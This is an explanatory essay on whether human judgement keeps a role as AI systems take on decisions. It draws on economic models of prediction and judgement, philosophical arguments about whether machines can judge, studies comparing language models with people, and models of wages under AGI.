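# Will human thinking keep a role as AI takes on judgement?

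## What is being asked, and what a judgement consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which are computer systems that do tasks normally needing human intelligence, now diagnose illness, draft legal arguments, forecast events, advise people on their private lives and carry out parts of scientific research. Until recently most people thought this work called for human judgement, meaning working out what matters in a situation, how much it matters, and what to do about it when no rule settles the answer. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and lawyers have asked whether human thinking will keep a role as machines take on such work, but they do not always mean the same thing by the question.

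Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present AI, put the question bluntly in his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023). He compared two ways of storing knowledge. Biological computation exploits the quirks of one piece of hardware, so what it has learned is lost when that hardware dies. A teacher can pass knowledge on only by getting a pupil to imitate the teacher's outputs, which is slow. A digital model can run as thousands of identical copies. Each copy can study different data, and the copies then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, the numbers in which a network holds its knowledge. Hinton concluded that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than we are. Even if he is right, it does not follow that people will have nothing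 to do or will have stopped running their own affairs.

### Contributing, earning and deciding

The question of whether human thinking will keep a role combines three others. The first is whether people will still be able to increase or improve what gets done by taking part. The second is whether anyone will pay them for it. The third is whether they will still make the decisions.

The answers can differ. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as machines that perform every economically useful task more productively than people. He argues that it would still be wasteful to leave people idle. Machines would specialise where their lead is greatest, and people would take the tasks in which they have the comparative advantage, meaning those where the economy gives up the least other output by using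 them. People would therefore still contribute, but they might not be able to live on their wages. In Susskind's earlier models, wages fall to zero as the remaining tasks shrink, while other economists get more optimistic results by assuming that the economy keeps creating new tasks suited to people.

Chess is the opposite case. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he put his hopes in teams of one person and one machine. Those hopes did not last, and Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds anything to the strongest programs. Yet the game has rarely been so popular, because audiences want to watch people play it, and a grandmaster can earn a living from chess without improving on the machine's moves.

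Deciding is also a separate matter. Many people think a human should pass criminal sentences even if a machine would do it better, and Susskind calls such convictions "moral limits" to automation. They are views about who should decide, not forecasts of who will. Useful, well-paid work doesn't guarantee a say in decisions either. For example, a driver may follow a routing program all day without choosing any of the route.

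Susskind also gives a reason to distrust confident lists of what machines cannot do. Economists once held that computers could take over "routine" tasks, whose rules people can state, but not others. Medical diagnosis seemed safe because doctors could not fully explain how they did it. Then software learned to classify images from many thousands of examples, without anyone having to explain how. A more durable approach is to ask what a decision contains before asking who can supply each part.

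### Prediction and judgement

The best-known division of this kind comes from *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), by the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. The paper starts from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker picks an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. Each pairing of action and state has a payoff, u(x, θ). A signal *s* changes the probabilities of the states, and the decision-maker then picks the action with the highest average payoff, weighted by those probabilities.

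Prediction supplies the probabilities. In this sense it need not concern the future. An estimate that a payment made a second ago was fraudulent, or that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, is also a prediction. The textbook takes the payoffs as known. Agrawal and colleagues ask how anyone comes to know them, and they call the process of finding out, which takes time and effort, "judgment". In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), the same three say more simply that prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes and judgement assigns values to their consequences. This is narrower than the everyday word, which also covers noticing that there is a decision to make.

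Their own example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is fraudulent, *F* the loss if the bank lets a fraud through, and *B* the cost of blocking an honest customer. The bank should block the payment if

p × F > (1 − p) × B,

which is the same as saying that *p* must exceed B / (B + F). With F = 900 and B = 100, the threshold is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. Now suppose the software puts the chance of fraud at 15%. Letting the payment through carries an expected loss of 0.15 × 900 = 135, and blocking it an expected cost of 0.85 × 100 = 85, so the bank blocks. A second bank agrees about everything except the honest customer, whose annoyance it prices at 300. Its threshold is 300 / 1,200, or 25%. Blocking now has an expected cost of 255 against the same 135, and the payment goes through.

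Both banks have the same software and the same 15%, but they disagree about *B*, so further evidence that the 15% is accurate wouldn't show which bank is right. *B* might include the lost fee and the chance that the customer leaves. But a traveller stranded abroad without money also suffers harm that doesn't appear in the bank's accounts, and someone has to decide whether *B* should include that harm.

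Perfect prediction would end this particular quarrel. If the bank knew for certain that a payment was fraudulent it would refuse it, whatever the values of *B* and *F*. Other decisions are less obliging. Imagine someone with an offer of a job in one of two cities, each equally likely, who does not know whether she would be happy in either. Staying put is worth 6 to her. Moving is worth 10 if the city suits her and 0 if it does not, and for each city the odds are even. On average moving is worth 5, so she stays. Tell her which city it will be, and moving is still worth 5, so a flawless prediction has gained her nothing. If instead she could work out at no cost how she would like each city, but not learn which one it would be, she would move only if both suited her, and her prospects would average 7. With both kinds of knowledge they average 8. These numbers are again invented, but the pattern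 is that of the model in the 2019 chapter, where prediction without judgement leaves the decision-maker exactly where she began. (In the full model judgement also takes time, and the delay eats into the gains.)

Working software has the same two parts. *Misaligned by Design*, a 2025 paper on machine learning, describes an AI system as a model that turns each case into a set of probabilities, followed by a rule that turns the probabilities into an action. A person chooses the rule and also the loss function, the formula that sets how heavily each sort of error counts while the model is learning. When a bank tells a customer that "the computer" refused the payment, somebody at the bank or its supplier had already decided, perhaps without noticing, how heavily to count the error of refusing an honest customer.

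The security writer Bruce Schneier draws the line elsewhere. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), he would give machines the decisions that turn on facts, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, and keep for people those in which values conflict, such as immigration policy. Few decisions fall wholly on one side. Whether a payment is fraudulent is a question of fact, but whether to block it when the chance of fraud is 15% also depends on values. Agrawal and colleagues quote a sample report giving a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone must still weigh the harm of a needless biopsy against that of a missed cancer. Even if people keep this judgement, a particular profession could lose it. Agrawal and colleagues add that the weighing might move from the radiologist to another doctor further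 along.

### When the machine learns the stakes as well

Agrawal and colleagues state in a footnote to the 2019 chapter that they assume only humans can judge, and they describe how that assumption could fail. The economics therefore does not support reading the split as a settled division of labour in which machines predict and people judge.

One way is for people to write the judgement down. On this account, a self-driving car can act alone because someone already knows what it should do in each situation, and the hard part was recognising the situation. Its speculation about where this leads is less comforting than the usual picture of people handling the hardest cases. Machines take the common situations, because experience has shown what to do in them. They may also take the rarest, because nobody knows better than to apply a default rule, and a machine can do that. People keep the cases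 in between, which software can identify but which come up too seldom for anyone to have settled the answer in advance.

The other way is for the machine to learn from what people do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) point out in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that whenever a person overrides a recommendation, the override becomes data. If the bank's staff regularly approve payments with an 8% chance of fraud and block those with a 12% chance, software can place their threshold near 10% and infer that they treat a missed fraud as about nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate customer. It doesn't need to know either cost in money, because the ratio is enough to decide which payments to block. The software can then apply the staff's judgement to payments they never see, by predicting what they would decide.

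But the software has learned how the staff behaved. If they blocked too readily because their managers punished missed frauds and ignored angry customers, the software will too. If a rival bank then makes it easy to switch accounts, and the cost of a blocked customer rises from 100 to 300, the figure derived from the old records will still be 10%, so someone or something has to notice that the cost has changed.

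Agrawal and colleagues list other obstacles: some events are too rare to learn from, privacy keeps some data out of reach, and workers who expect the machine to replace them have a motive to spoil its training. These obstacles are real but not equally serious. People also lack experience of rare events. And a system trained on a large part of the written record has examples of judgement from far outside any one firm, so an unwilling workforce matters less than it did in 2018. Later economic models differ on how much of judgement AI will take over. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that better cognitive tools always make skill at spotting opportunities more valuable. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without instruction at each one, take over both that skill and the weighing of payoffs.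 Whether a machine that does all this is truly judging is a philosophical question.

AI models have changed a good deal in the meantime. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra within nine days of one another in November 2026. It also gives Anthropic's own scores for Fable 5.2, which are 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, with the use of tools. Google says that Carbon has worked inside the company for days at a stretch, tracing and repairing faults in large bodies of code (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which is sold only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in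 the Firefox browser during testing (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). By OpenAI's count, weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November (Newsroom America, 2 December 2026). Nearly all of these are companies' claims about their own products. They also come mostly from work in which someone can check the result, for example by running a repaired program, and there is no comparable test for whether a bank has given the right weight to an honest customer's inconvenience.

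### Who decides, and who only signs

The bank can give the software very different amounts of power, however capable it is. If the software serves as an adviser, an analyst sees the 15%, looks at the customer's history and makes up her own mind. If the analyst's role is only to approve, the software proposes blocking the payment and she confirms or refuses. If the bank delegates the decision fully, the software blocks the payment and no one at the bank reviews it unless the customer complains. Banks can also mix the three, letting software act alone on clear cases and send doubtful ones to staff.

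In that mixed arrangement, the cut-offs determine much of the outcome. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, distinguishes assessing a case against a criterion, which machines may soon do very cheaply, from judging which grounds matter, and distinguishes both from authorisation, the step that commits an organisation to act. He notes that a policy can authorise actions in advance, so that no human approver is present when they happen. In such a case, the human choice was made by whoever wrote the policy, perhaps years earlier and without any particular customer in mind.

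This is why formal authority, the recognised right to make or approve a decision, needs separating from effective influence, the actual power to change the outcome. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by the technology executive Tony Bader for the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a recruiter who reviews a shortlist drawn up by AI. If 400 people apply and the list has ten names, the recruiter may interview all ten carefully, reject the top-ranked candidate and hire the lowest-ranked. She has real influence over which of the ten gets the job, but she did not choose who was left off, and unless she can look through the other 390 applications, she can't tell whether the best candidate was among them. The article doesn't measure how often approvers overrule such systems, but this point hardly depends on that, because any shortlist excludes people before the approver sees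 it.

People can also have sensible reasons to give up influence while keeping every formal power. In the 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues model a manager with authority over many kinds of decision, who judges each kind less well the more kinds she watches. Her best course is to watch those where her judgement is worth most and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, including some in which she would have done better than the machine. If the decisions that most need her become more frequent, she watches fewer kinds so that she can judge those well, and leaves more to the machine. The result depends on the assumption that judgement gets worse as attention is spread more widely, and the model doesn't measure how quickly this happens in a real office. It does show that people can lose control without being lazy or mistaken about the machine's abilities.

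A right to take a decision back has the same weakness. The bank may be free to switch off its fraud software at any time, but that freedom is of little use if nobody there still looks at enough payments to see a reason to do so.

### What can count as evidence

No study can observe the future, and some critics object to speculating about it. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar reports their complaints that such work feeds hype, draws attention from present harms and treats technology as destiny. He defends it on condition that it stays humble and keeps to possibilities that people can understand reasonably well from present knowledge of AI. It is therefore important to know what each kind of evidence can support. A philosophical argument can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, for instance that people ought to keep sentencing in human hands, but it doesn't make them more likely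 to do so. An economic model traces what would happen to wages or control if its assumptions held. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, since the researcher can change the machine's advice and watch what people do with it, but they use the systems of their day and usually put little at stake for the participants. Even many experiments in which people deferred to a machine would not show what will happen to wages. In studies of hospitals, firms and deployed systems, the stakes are real but the causes are hard to untangle. Surveys record what people say they want, which may change as machines improve. Laws record who holds formal authority, which a legislature can change and which may reveal little about effective influence, since a statute that requires a human signature cannot show that the person signing had read the file.

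## Arguments about whether machines can judge

Software can learn from a bank's staff which payments to treat as suspicious, and can then flag such payments on its own. People who deny that this is judging mostly accept that the software works, but they argue that calculation, however good, lacks something that judging needs. They disagree about what is missing, which matters because a better machine might supply some of the things they propose but not others.

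### What calculation is supposed to lack

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early program that held typed conversations. It disturbed him that users thought it intelligent. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which argued that certain decisions should not be handed to computers. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computation that can be programmed, from choosing, which comes from judgement and can take in emotion and other things that can't be quantified. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes the passage in which Weizenbaum refused to apply the word "judgment" to computers. He wrote that logic alone would produce their decisions, so each could have only one outcome.

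That reason is weaker now, because large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, usually pick their words partly by chance and can answer the same question differently twice. But people wouldn't call this randomness judgement either. Weizenbaum gave a better reason. He wrote that computers might sometimes reach the correct decision in a court or a psychiatric clinic, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His argument assumes that whoever decides about another person's life must be able to justify the decision on grounds that people can accept. Suppose a defendant asks why he got three years, and the honest reply is that people with his record and his postcode usually get three years. That may be an excellent prediction of what a good judge would have decided, but it isn't a reason to give him that sentence.

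Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that machines lack the commitment that judgement requires. *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk by Smith, uses "reckoning" for the calculation at which computers excel, whether their programs learn from data or follow written rules. The University of Toronto's announcement of the book described judgement in his sense as deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith holds that a judge has to care whether what she believes is true of the world, and has to act as someone bound by it. If a bank clerk's screen lists a customer as dead while he stands at the counter, the clerk knows the record is wrong because she takes it to be about the man in front of her. On Smith's view, the software only handles the record,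 and the record is about the man only because people read it that way.

It is unclear what would count as a machine having this commitment. Software with a camera could also notice the customer and correct the file. Better systems could acquire commitment if it means reliably correcting one's records against the world. If it means something that no behaviour could reveal, it is hard to see how anyone knows that the clerk has it. Smith seems to leave room for better systems to acquire it, since a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes the book's central thesis as being about AI systems "as we currently know them".

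The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that machines have no stake in anything. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she calls an AI tool "dark inside" because it feels no pain, joy, fear or love and has no sense of its place in the world. She mainly objects to measuring intelligence by tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. Vallor argues that, by that measure, playing with one's child hardly counts as intelligent, and Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War, was already superhuman at one thing. When she challenged Bengio at a conference in 2023, he asked, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?"

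Although Vallor allows that the brain may be a kind of computer, she does not accept that people are *only* performers of tasks. This is a good defence of the worth of human beings, but it leaves open how well a machine without feelings would weigh a needless biopsy against a missed cancer. Having a stake can even disqualify a judge, as when the judge stands to gain from the case. Vallor means something broader by a stake, such as knowing from one's own life what it is to lose one's freedom. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, examines the related premise that nobody can be a moral agent without the capacity to feel. She compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which are physically identical to conscious people but experience nothing, and concludes that algorithms are not moral agents. If she is right, greater accuracy wouldn't make them moral agents, though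 the capacity to feel might.

Management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum give the most detailed version of the case in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (2021). They borrow Smith's word "reckoning" but base their argument on how values enter a decision. They follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that judging includes finding out which values are at stake in a situation. A shorter version in MIT Sloan Management Review, *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, says that this takes imagination and empathy as well as reasoning. Calculation, by contrast, needs its values in advance, as data. The bank's software must have a figure for the cost of blocking an honest customer before it can start. A person who takes a call from a traveller stranded abroad may realise while talking that the figure left something out.

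They argue that judgement can therefore use calculation but can never be part of it, so anyone who tries to program ethics into a machine ends up replacing judgement with calculation. They discuss the Moral Machine, an MIT experiment that collected public preferences about what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. They say that training cars on the results would reduce a moral question to a popular vote.

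Moser and colleagues were considering systems that learn from examples labelled by people and systems that learn by trial and error towards a goal set by people. Language models fit this description less neatly. People also set the goal of their training, but they do not list every consideration that may come up in a case, and a model can mention the stranded traveller even though nobody at the bank listed her situation. People still dispute whether this means the model values anything. The essay's warning doesn't depend on the answer, because people may mistake a machine's output for judgement and act on it even if machines cannot judge. The essay cites the Dutch government's resignation in 2021, after officials had relied on such calculation to look for fraud in a tax relief scheme for families.

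### Judging by results

Bengio also asked Vallor why a machine made of silicon could not perform any computation that a brain performs. The opposing argument behind his question is that people credit a judge with judgement without examining her neurons, if her decisions are sound, she notices what others miss, and she changes her mind for good reasons when a case turns out to be unusual. If a system did all this as well as she does, it would be judging, and anyone who denied it would be insisting on something that made no difference to any decision.

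The argument that machines can judge needs more than evidence that their verdicts match people's. *Who Does What?*, a survey of the roles researchers give to language models, notes that some of the studies it covers found correlations between models' ratings and people's. But agreement depends on whose ratings are used. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* reports that models' moral evaluations agree well with those of English-speaking participants and less well with those of people around the world. Even perfect agreement with one population would show only that a model can predict that population's ratings, as a good pollster can.

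The second half of the argument is that human judgement often fails to meet the standard its defenders set. People tend to believe a statement more readily if it is easy to read or they have heard it before. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked 50 people without special training whether Italian news sites were reliable. Their verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with those of NewsGuard, a company whose assessors rate news sites against published criteria. If these people were judging, even badly, then a machine's mistakes alone don't show that it isn't judging.

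The same study looked at how language models reach such verdicts. The researchers first gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third of these, and the models as a group were more likely to reject a reliable site if it was politically right-leaning.

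Then the researchers removed the homepages and supplied only the web addresses. They scored the answers by F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses cases and when it raises false alarms. Google's Gemini dropped from 0.86 to 0.78, and OpenAI's GPT from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore do most of the task without reading anything the sites had published, presumably because their training text included information about each site's reputation. Loru and colleagues coined the word "epistemia" for the danger they saw here, an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces checking.

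A chain of Gemini agents followed the same procedure as the 50 human participants. Each group chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and judged the site's reliability. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first, but the agents regularly placed openness about ownership in the top three, while the people often put it last and cared more about emotive language and the quality of the writing. The agents caught every unreliable site, but they also rejected 77% of the sites that the people had accepted.

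Similar verdicts can evidently come from different methods, and the method matters once circumstances change. Suppose a propagandist buys a respected newspaper. The web address stays the same, so a model that relies on reputation will misjudge the paper until news of the sale gets into its training text, whereas a careful reader might notice within a week. Anyone who wants to judge a machine by its results should therefore include cases like this, where a familiar clue no longer leads to the right answer.

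The study doesn't show, however, that people judge while machines only match patterns. A media expert who heard the name of a famous newspaper would also answer from memory. Gemini did better with the homepage than without it, so it was using information from the page. On ownership, the agents were closer than the participants to the habits of professional fact-checkers. The researchers did not observe the participants' reasoning, but inferred from earlier psychological work that people who ranked accuracy first had probably thought about the content. Those people's verdicts suggest that the thinking did not help much. The direct comparison covered only 27 sites, and the models are now old.

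Members of the same group have drawn stronger conclusions elsewhere. In Scientific American, they argue that models match human answers for reasons that are nothing like human reasoning. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models form beliefs and lists seven differences between models and people, including experience, motivation and value. These claims may be true, but an experiment on news sites can't establish them, because a system that forms beliefs might also rely on reputation when that is the quickest way to an answer.

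### Minds made by their limits

The psychologist Tom Griffiths, of Princeton University, compares human and machine minds by the limits they work under rather than by a definition of judgement. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argues that three limits shape the problems human minds have to solve. Life is short, so people must learn quickly from few examples. A brain can do only so much computing, so people must choose what to think about and break large problems into parts. And people cannot copy their knowledge into another person's head, so they teach, write things down and build on what earlier generations found out. Engineers can relax all of these limits for a machine by adding data or processors, or by copying it. Hinton had used the ease of copying to argue that digital intelligence would probably win. Griffiths's argument suggests that minds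 formed under different limits will differ in kind, and that it is a mistake to rank them on a single scale.

The gap between how much data people and machines learn from is clearest in language. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the report of a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, puts a child's exposure at under 100 million words by the age of 13. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first contest, gives a range of 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), BERT, an early language model, was trained on 3.3 billion words, and Chinchilla, a later one, on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla's total is 14,000 times the upper figure of 100 million for a child. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual gap at 1,000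 to 10,000 times.

These ratios somewhat exaggerate the child's advantage, because a child also sees and handles the things that words refer to, and talks to people who answer. A model, meanwhile, learns a good deal from its trillion words that no 13-year-old knows, such as tax law. Engineers can also narrow the gap. In the second BabyLM contest, the best entries used new training texts, designs or training objectives, and scores rose with the amount of computing even though the organisers had capped the number of words. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that a memory that fades, as a person's does, helped models learn language from a child-sized body of text. Engineers can therefore sometimes build in a human limit that turns out to be useful. But *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on what individual children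 heard between the ages of six months and three years, still puts the gap at many orders of magnitude.

### Whether a different mind stays needed

Even if Griffiths is right that human intelligence is different in kind from machine intelligence, that difference alone does not make people necessary for decisions. A sundial works on different principles from a quartz watch, but hardly anybody needs one. People will remain needed only if the difference improves decisions, machines cannot get the same improvement another way, and the improvement is worth what a person's time costs.

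Learning from few examples is the most promising candidate for an advantage that people will keep. When a new kind of fraud appears, a bank may have only three cases to learn from, and an employee who can work out the method from those is valuable. But the amount of text used to train a model is a poor guide to how many examples it needs to learn something new. Because of that training, the model may also need only three. The cost of training also looks smaller once the bank's supplier has spread it over a million copies. Margondai and colleagues list learning from little data as an advantage people retain, but they add that the human advantages on their list have been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

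A second candidate is that different minds make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, a person gets 80% right, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 260 cases, and the machine will be right in 180 of them and wrong in 80. Siding with the person every time would make the results worse, but the disagreements are still a useful warning, because anyone who could settle those 260 cases by looking more closely would remove 80 of the machine's 100 errors. If the machine improves to 990 right while the person's accuracy stays the same and their errors remain unrelated, they will disagree in 206 cases, and the machine will be wrong in only 8. Checking the disagreements would then find a machine error in about one case in 26, down from nearly one in three.

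Twenty-six closer looks may be worthwhile when a life is at stake in each case, but probably not for card payments. The assumption that the person's errors are unrelated to the model's can also fail in either direction. A model trained on human writing may have picked up human mistakes, in which case the person catches fewer. Or it may get a whole class of cases wrong that any adult would get right, which makes the person's review more useful than the average suggests. The argument from biology gives a reason to expect some useful difference between human and machine judgement, but not to expect that the difference will stay worth paying for.

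People may keep doing things that nobody needs them for, such as playing chess. Vallor recalls the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that home cooking gained prestige after the microwave oven arrived. People might likewise value making up their own minds. They would then keep thinking for themselves in their own affairs, but this would not give a hospital or a bank a reason to consult them.

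### Cannot and should not

Much of this literature conflates the claim that AI *cannot* judge with the claim that it *should not*. Better performance could refute the first claim but not, by itself, the second, which is about what people may properly hand over and might hold even for a machine that judged perfectly.

Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions but said that they ought not to be given them. One of his reasons applies only until computers can be made wise. Since nobody *now* has a way of making them wise, he argued, nobody ought *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. His other reason has no such limit, because he said that computers would "always and necessarily" reach their decisions on bases that no human being should accept. Berry takes up this unconditional objection and proposes to call a problem "uncomputable" when a society considers it unfit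 for computation, even if a machine could solve it.

Moser and den Hond's 2021 essay mostly argues that calculation cannot become judgement. It also cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who holds that even if engineers could build a machine that met the requirements for moral agency, doing so would be neither necessary nor desirable. Their separate chapter, *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, argues that AI may change human morality even when its output contains no error or bias. Because people's norms shape their decisions and their decisions in turn shape their norms, a society that lets machines decide will come to hold different norms.

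However, to show that handing over decisions makes morality poorer in general, den Hond and Moser would have to say which moral changes are for the worse and why. By the 2021 essay's own account, morality has always changed as technology made new things possible, so change alone is not a loss. The essay gives the examples of children who learned to bark orders at voice assistants instead of saying "please", which their parents thought rude, and of fitness trackers, which encourage people to think of health as a set of readings. Most people would regret the first change, but the second may be a loss for one wearer and a help to another. Evidence about how people behave once they stop deciding would help, but it would not be enough on its own.

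Refusing to let machines judge can also do harm, and the harm grows as the machines improve. If software gave fairer sentences than human judges do, a country that barred it from court on principle would keep some people in prison longer than they deserved. That may still be the right policy, since citizens might reasonably insist that only a person who can answer to them may take away their freedom. But they would owe the prisoner an explanation, and they could no longer justify the policy by saying that the machine cannot really judge.

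## Economic models of who does the thinking

A hospital or bank that can buy a machine's verdict will compare its price with an employee's salary, whether or not philosophers call the verdict a judgement. Economists have modelled this comparison, assuming that machines could do most or all paid thinking. They ask which parts people would still do and how much they would earn for it. The answers depend mostly on what the economists assume is scarce.

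### What comparative advantage protects

Susskind's claim that idle people would be a waste even in a world of superior machines rests on the principle of comparative advantage, which an invented example can illustrate. In an hour, an AI system can write ten market reports, worth $10 each, or give two counselling sessions. A person can write one report or give one session in the same time. The machine is better at both jobs, but each session it gives takes half an hour, in which it could have written five reports worth $50. A person who gives the session forgoes only one report, worth $10. While AI time is scarce, it therefore pays to have the machine write reports and the person counsel, and a clinic would pay her up to $50 a session before switching to the machine.

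Now suppose that anyone can buy an extra AI-hour for $1. The clinic no longer has to take a machine off reports to provide counselling. It can buy the half hour needed for a session for 50 cents, so it will pay a person at most 50 cents for the same session. She is as good a counsellor as she was, and she still has the comparative advantage in counselling, because a session still uses as much machine time as five reports. Comparative advantage ensures that there is a task for her, but not that the task pays a living wage.

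How bad this is for her depends on other prices. Competition will push the price of a report down to about 10 cents, so an hour of counselling still buys five reports. If everything she needed were as cheap to produce as a report, she would have lost nothing. But her rent need not fall as far, because cheap AI-hours do not make more land.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, follows the case of ever more plentiful machine time to its limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic. His model starts with an equation for the amount of any one kind of work that gets done:

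X = L + Q / α

Here *L* is human labour, *Q is* compute (the processing capacity AI runs on), and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If we measure compute in AI-hours, α is 0.5 for the counselling session and 0.1 for the report. Three hours of human counselling and two AI-hours then give 3 + 2 / 0.5 = 7 sessions.

Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of AGI, and that the economy's total compute keeps growing without limit. Under this definition, AGI could do any work, but some of it may take too much compute to be worthwhile. He counts the energy that robots use as part of the compute, so the model covers physical work. He also includes work that seems to need a human presence. He asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if a system matched the world's best, knew them perfectly and never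 tired, or would keep a sick child from better medical care because it lacked the human touch. He thinks enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so he treats such work as having a high α rather than as impossible to automate.

He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if output can keep growing only with more and more of it, or with its value rising without limit. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed amount and a bounded price while the economy grows. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, advancing science, logistics, national security and decision making. His examples of supplementary work include literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. He offers these lists only as illustrations. The distinction isn't a ranking of importance, since a country with a fixed number of judges might be a worse place to live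 but could still go on getting richer.

Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although comparative advantage seems to imply that people and machines should divide it. Suppose machines produced all the energy and people made all the decisions. As compute grew, energy would become more plentiful while the number of decision-makers stayed the same, so one more unit of energy would add very little and one more decision would add a great deal. Eventually, moving some compute into decision making would raise output, even if machines were relatively bad at it. Restrepo points out that the textbook theory of trade allows for this. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative price. People might go on making decisions in such an economy, but growth would no longer depend on them.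 Only supplementary work might remain entirely human, because the compute would be worth more elsewhere.

The change matters for wages because of how human work and compute then combine. In many standard models labour and machines multiply each other, so that more machines make each worker more valuable. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, the two simply add up. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

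Y = A × (Q + the compute that human work replaces),

where *A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. A counselling session given by a person adds exactly what half an AI-hour would have added. Competitive employers pay workers what they add, so a worker's wage converges to *A* times the compute she saves in the most compute-hungry job she can do. Someone who can both counsel and write reports should counsel, since that saves 0.5 of an AI-hour and a report saves only 0.1. People in supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this ceiling, because if they cost more than the compute, employers would switch.

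Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero even if no wages fall. If doing everyone's work would take 100 units of compute and the economy has another 100, labour receives half of all income. If the economy has another 9,900, labour receives 1%. Restrepo suggests that total compute will far exceed the human contribution. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹, and that they could eventually perform as many as 10⁵⁴.

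On these figures, the limit may also be far away. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains still perform 80,000 times as many operations a second as the world's computers do at 10²¹. If the world's compute doubled every year from that level, the ceiling on labour's share would take between 23 and 30 years to fall to 1%. But brains are a poor measure of α, the compute needed to do the *work*. A pocket calculator does sums with a tiny fraction of the compute a brain uses, and if software turns out to do accountancy or diagnosis with similarly little, the ceiling on those wages will be much lower and will take effect much sooner.

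Restrepo extends the model to scientific research. In such models, the pace of discovery currently depends on the number of researchers. If compute can do all the bottleneck work in science, progress depends on compute instead, and human scientists contribute a shrinking share of it. For example, if compute grows by 20% a year, but its effect on technology is halved because ideas get harder to find, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. The model produces explosive growth only if compute itself grows explosively.

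### Whether workers end up better off

More optimistically, Restrepo also shows that total wages can't be lower after AGI than before it if compute and human labour are the only scarce resources. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce what people used to produce. If they added more to output there than outside, moving them would raise the economy's total output, which contradicts his assumption that competitive markets already arrange production efficiently. The workers must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it.

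The proof fails once something else is scarce. Workers in the zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid an economy full of machines that also used them. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of both and that, even if it did not, the total of wages and returns to land would still rise. That total could rise while wages fell, leaving a counsellor who rents worse off.

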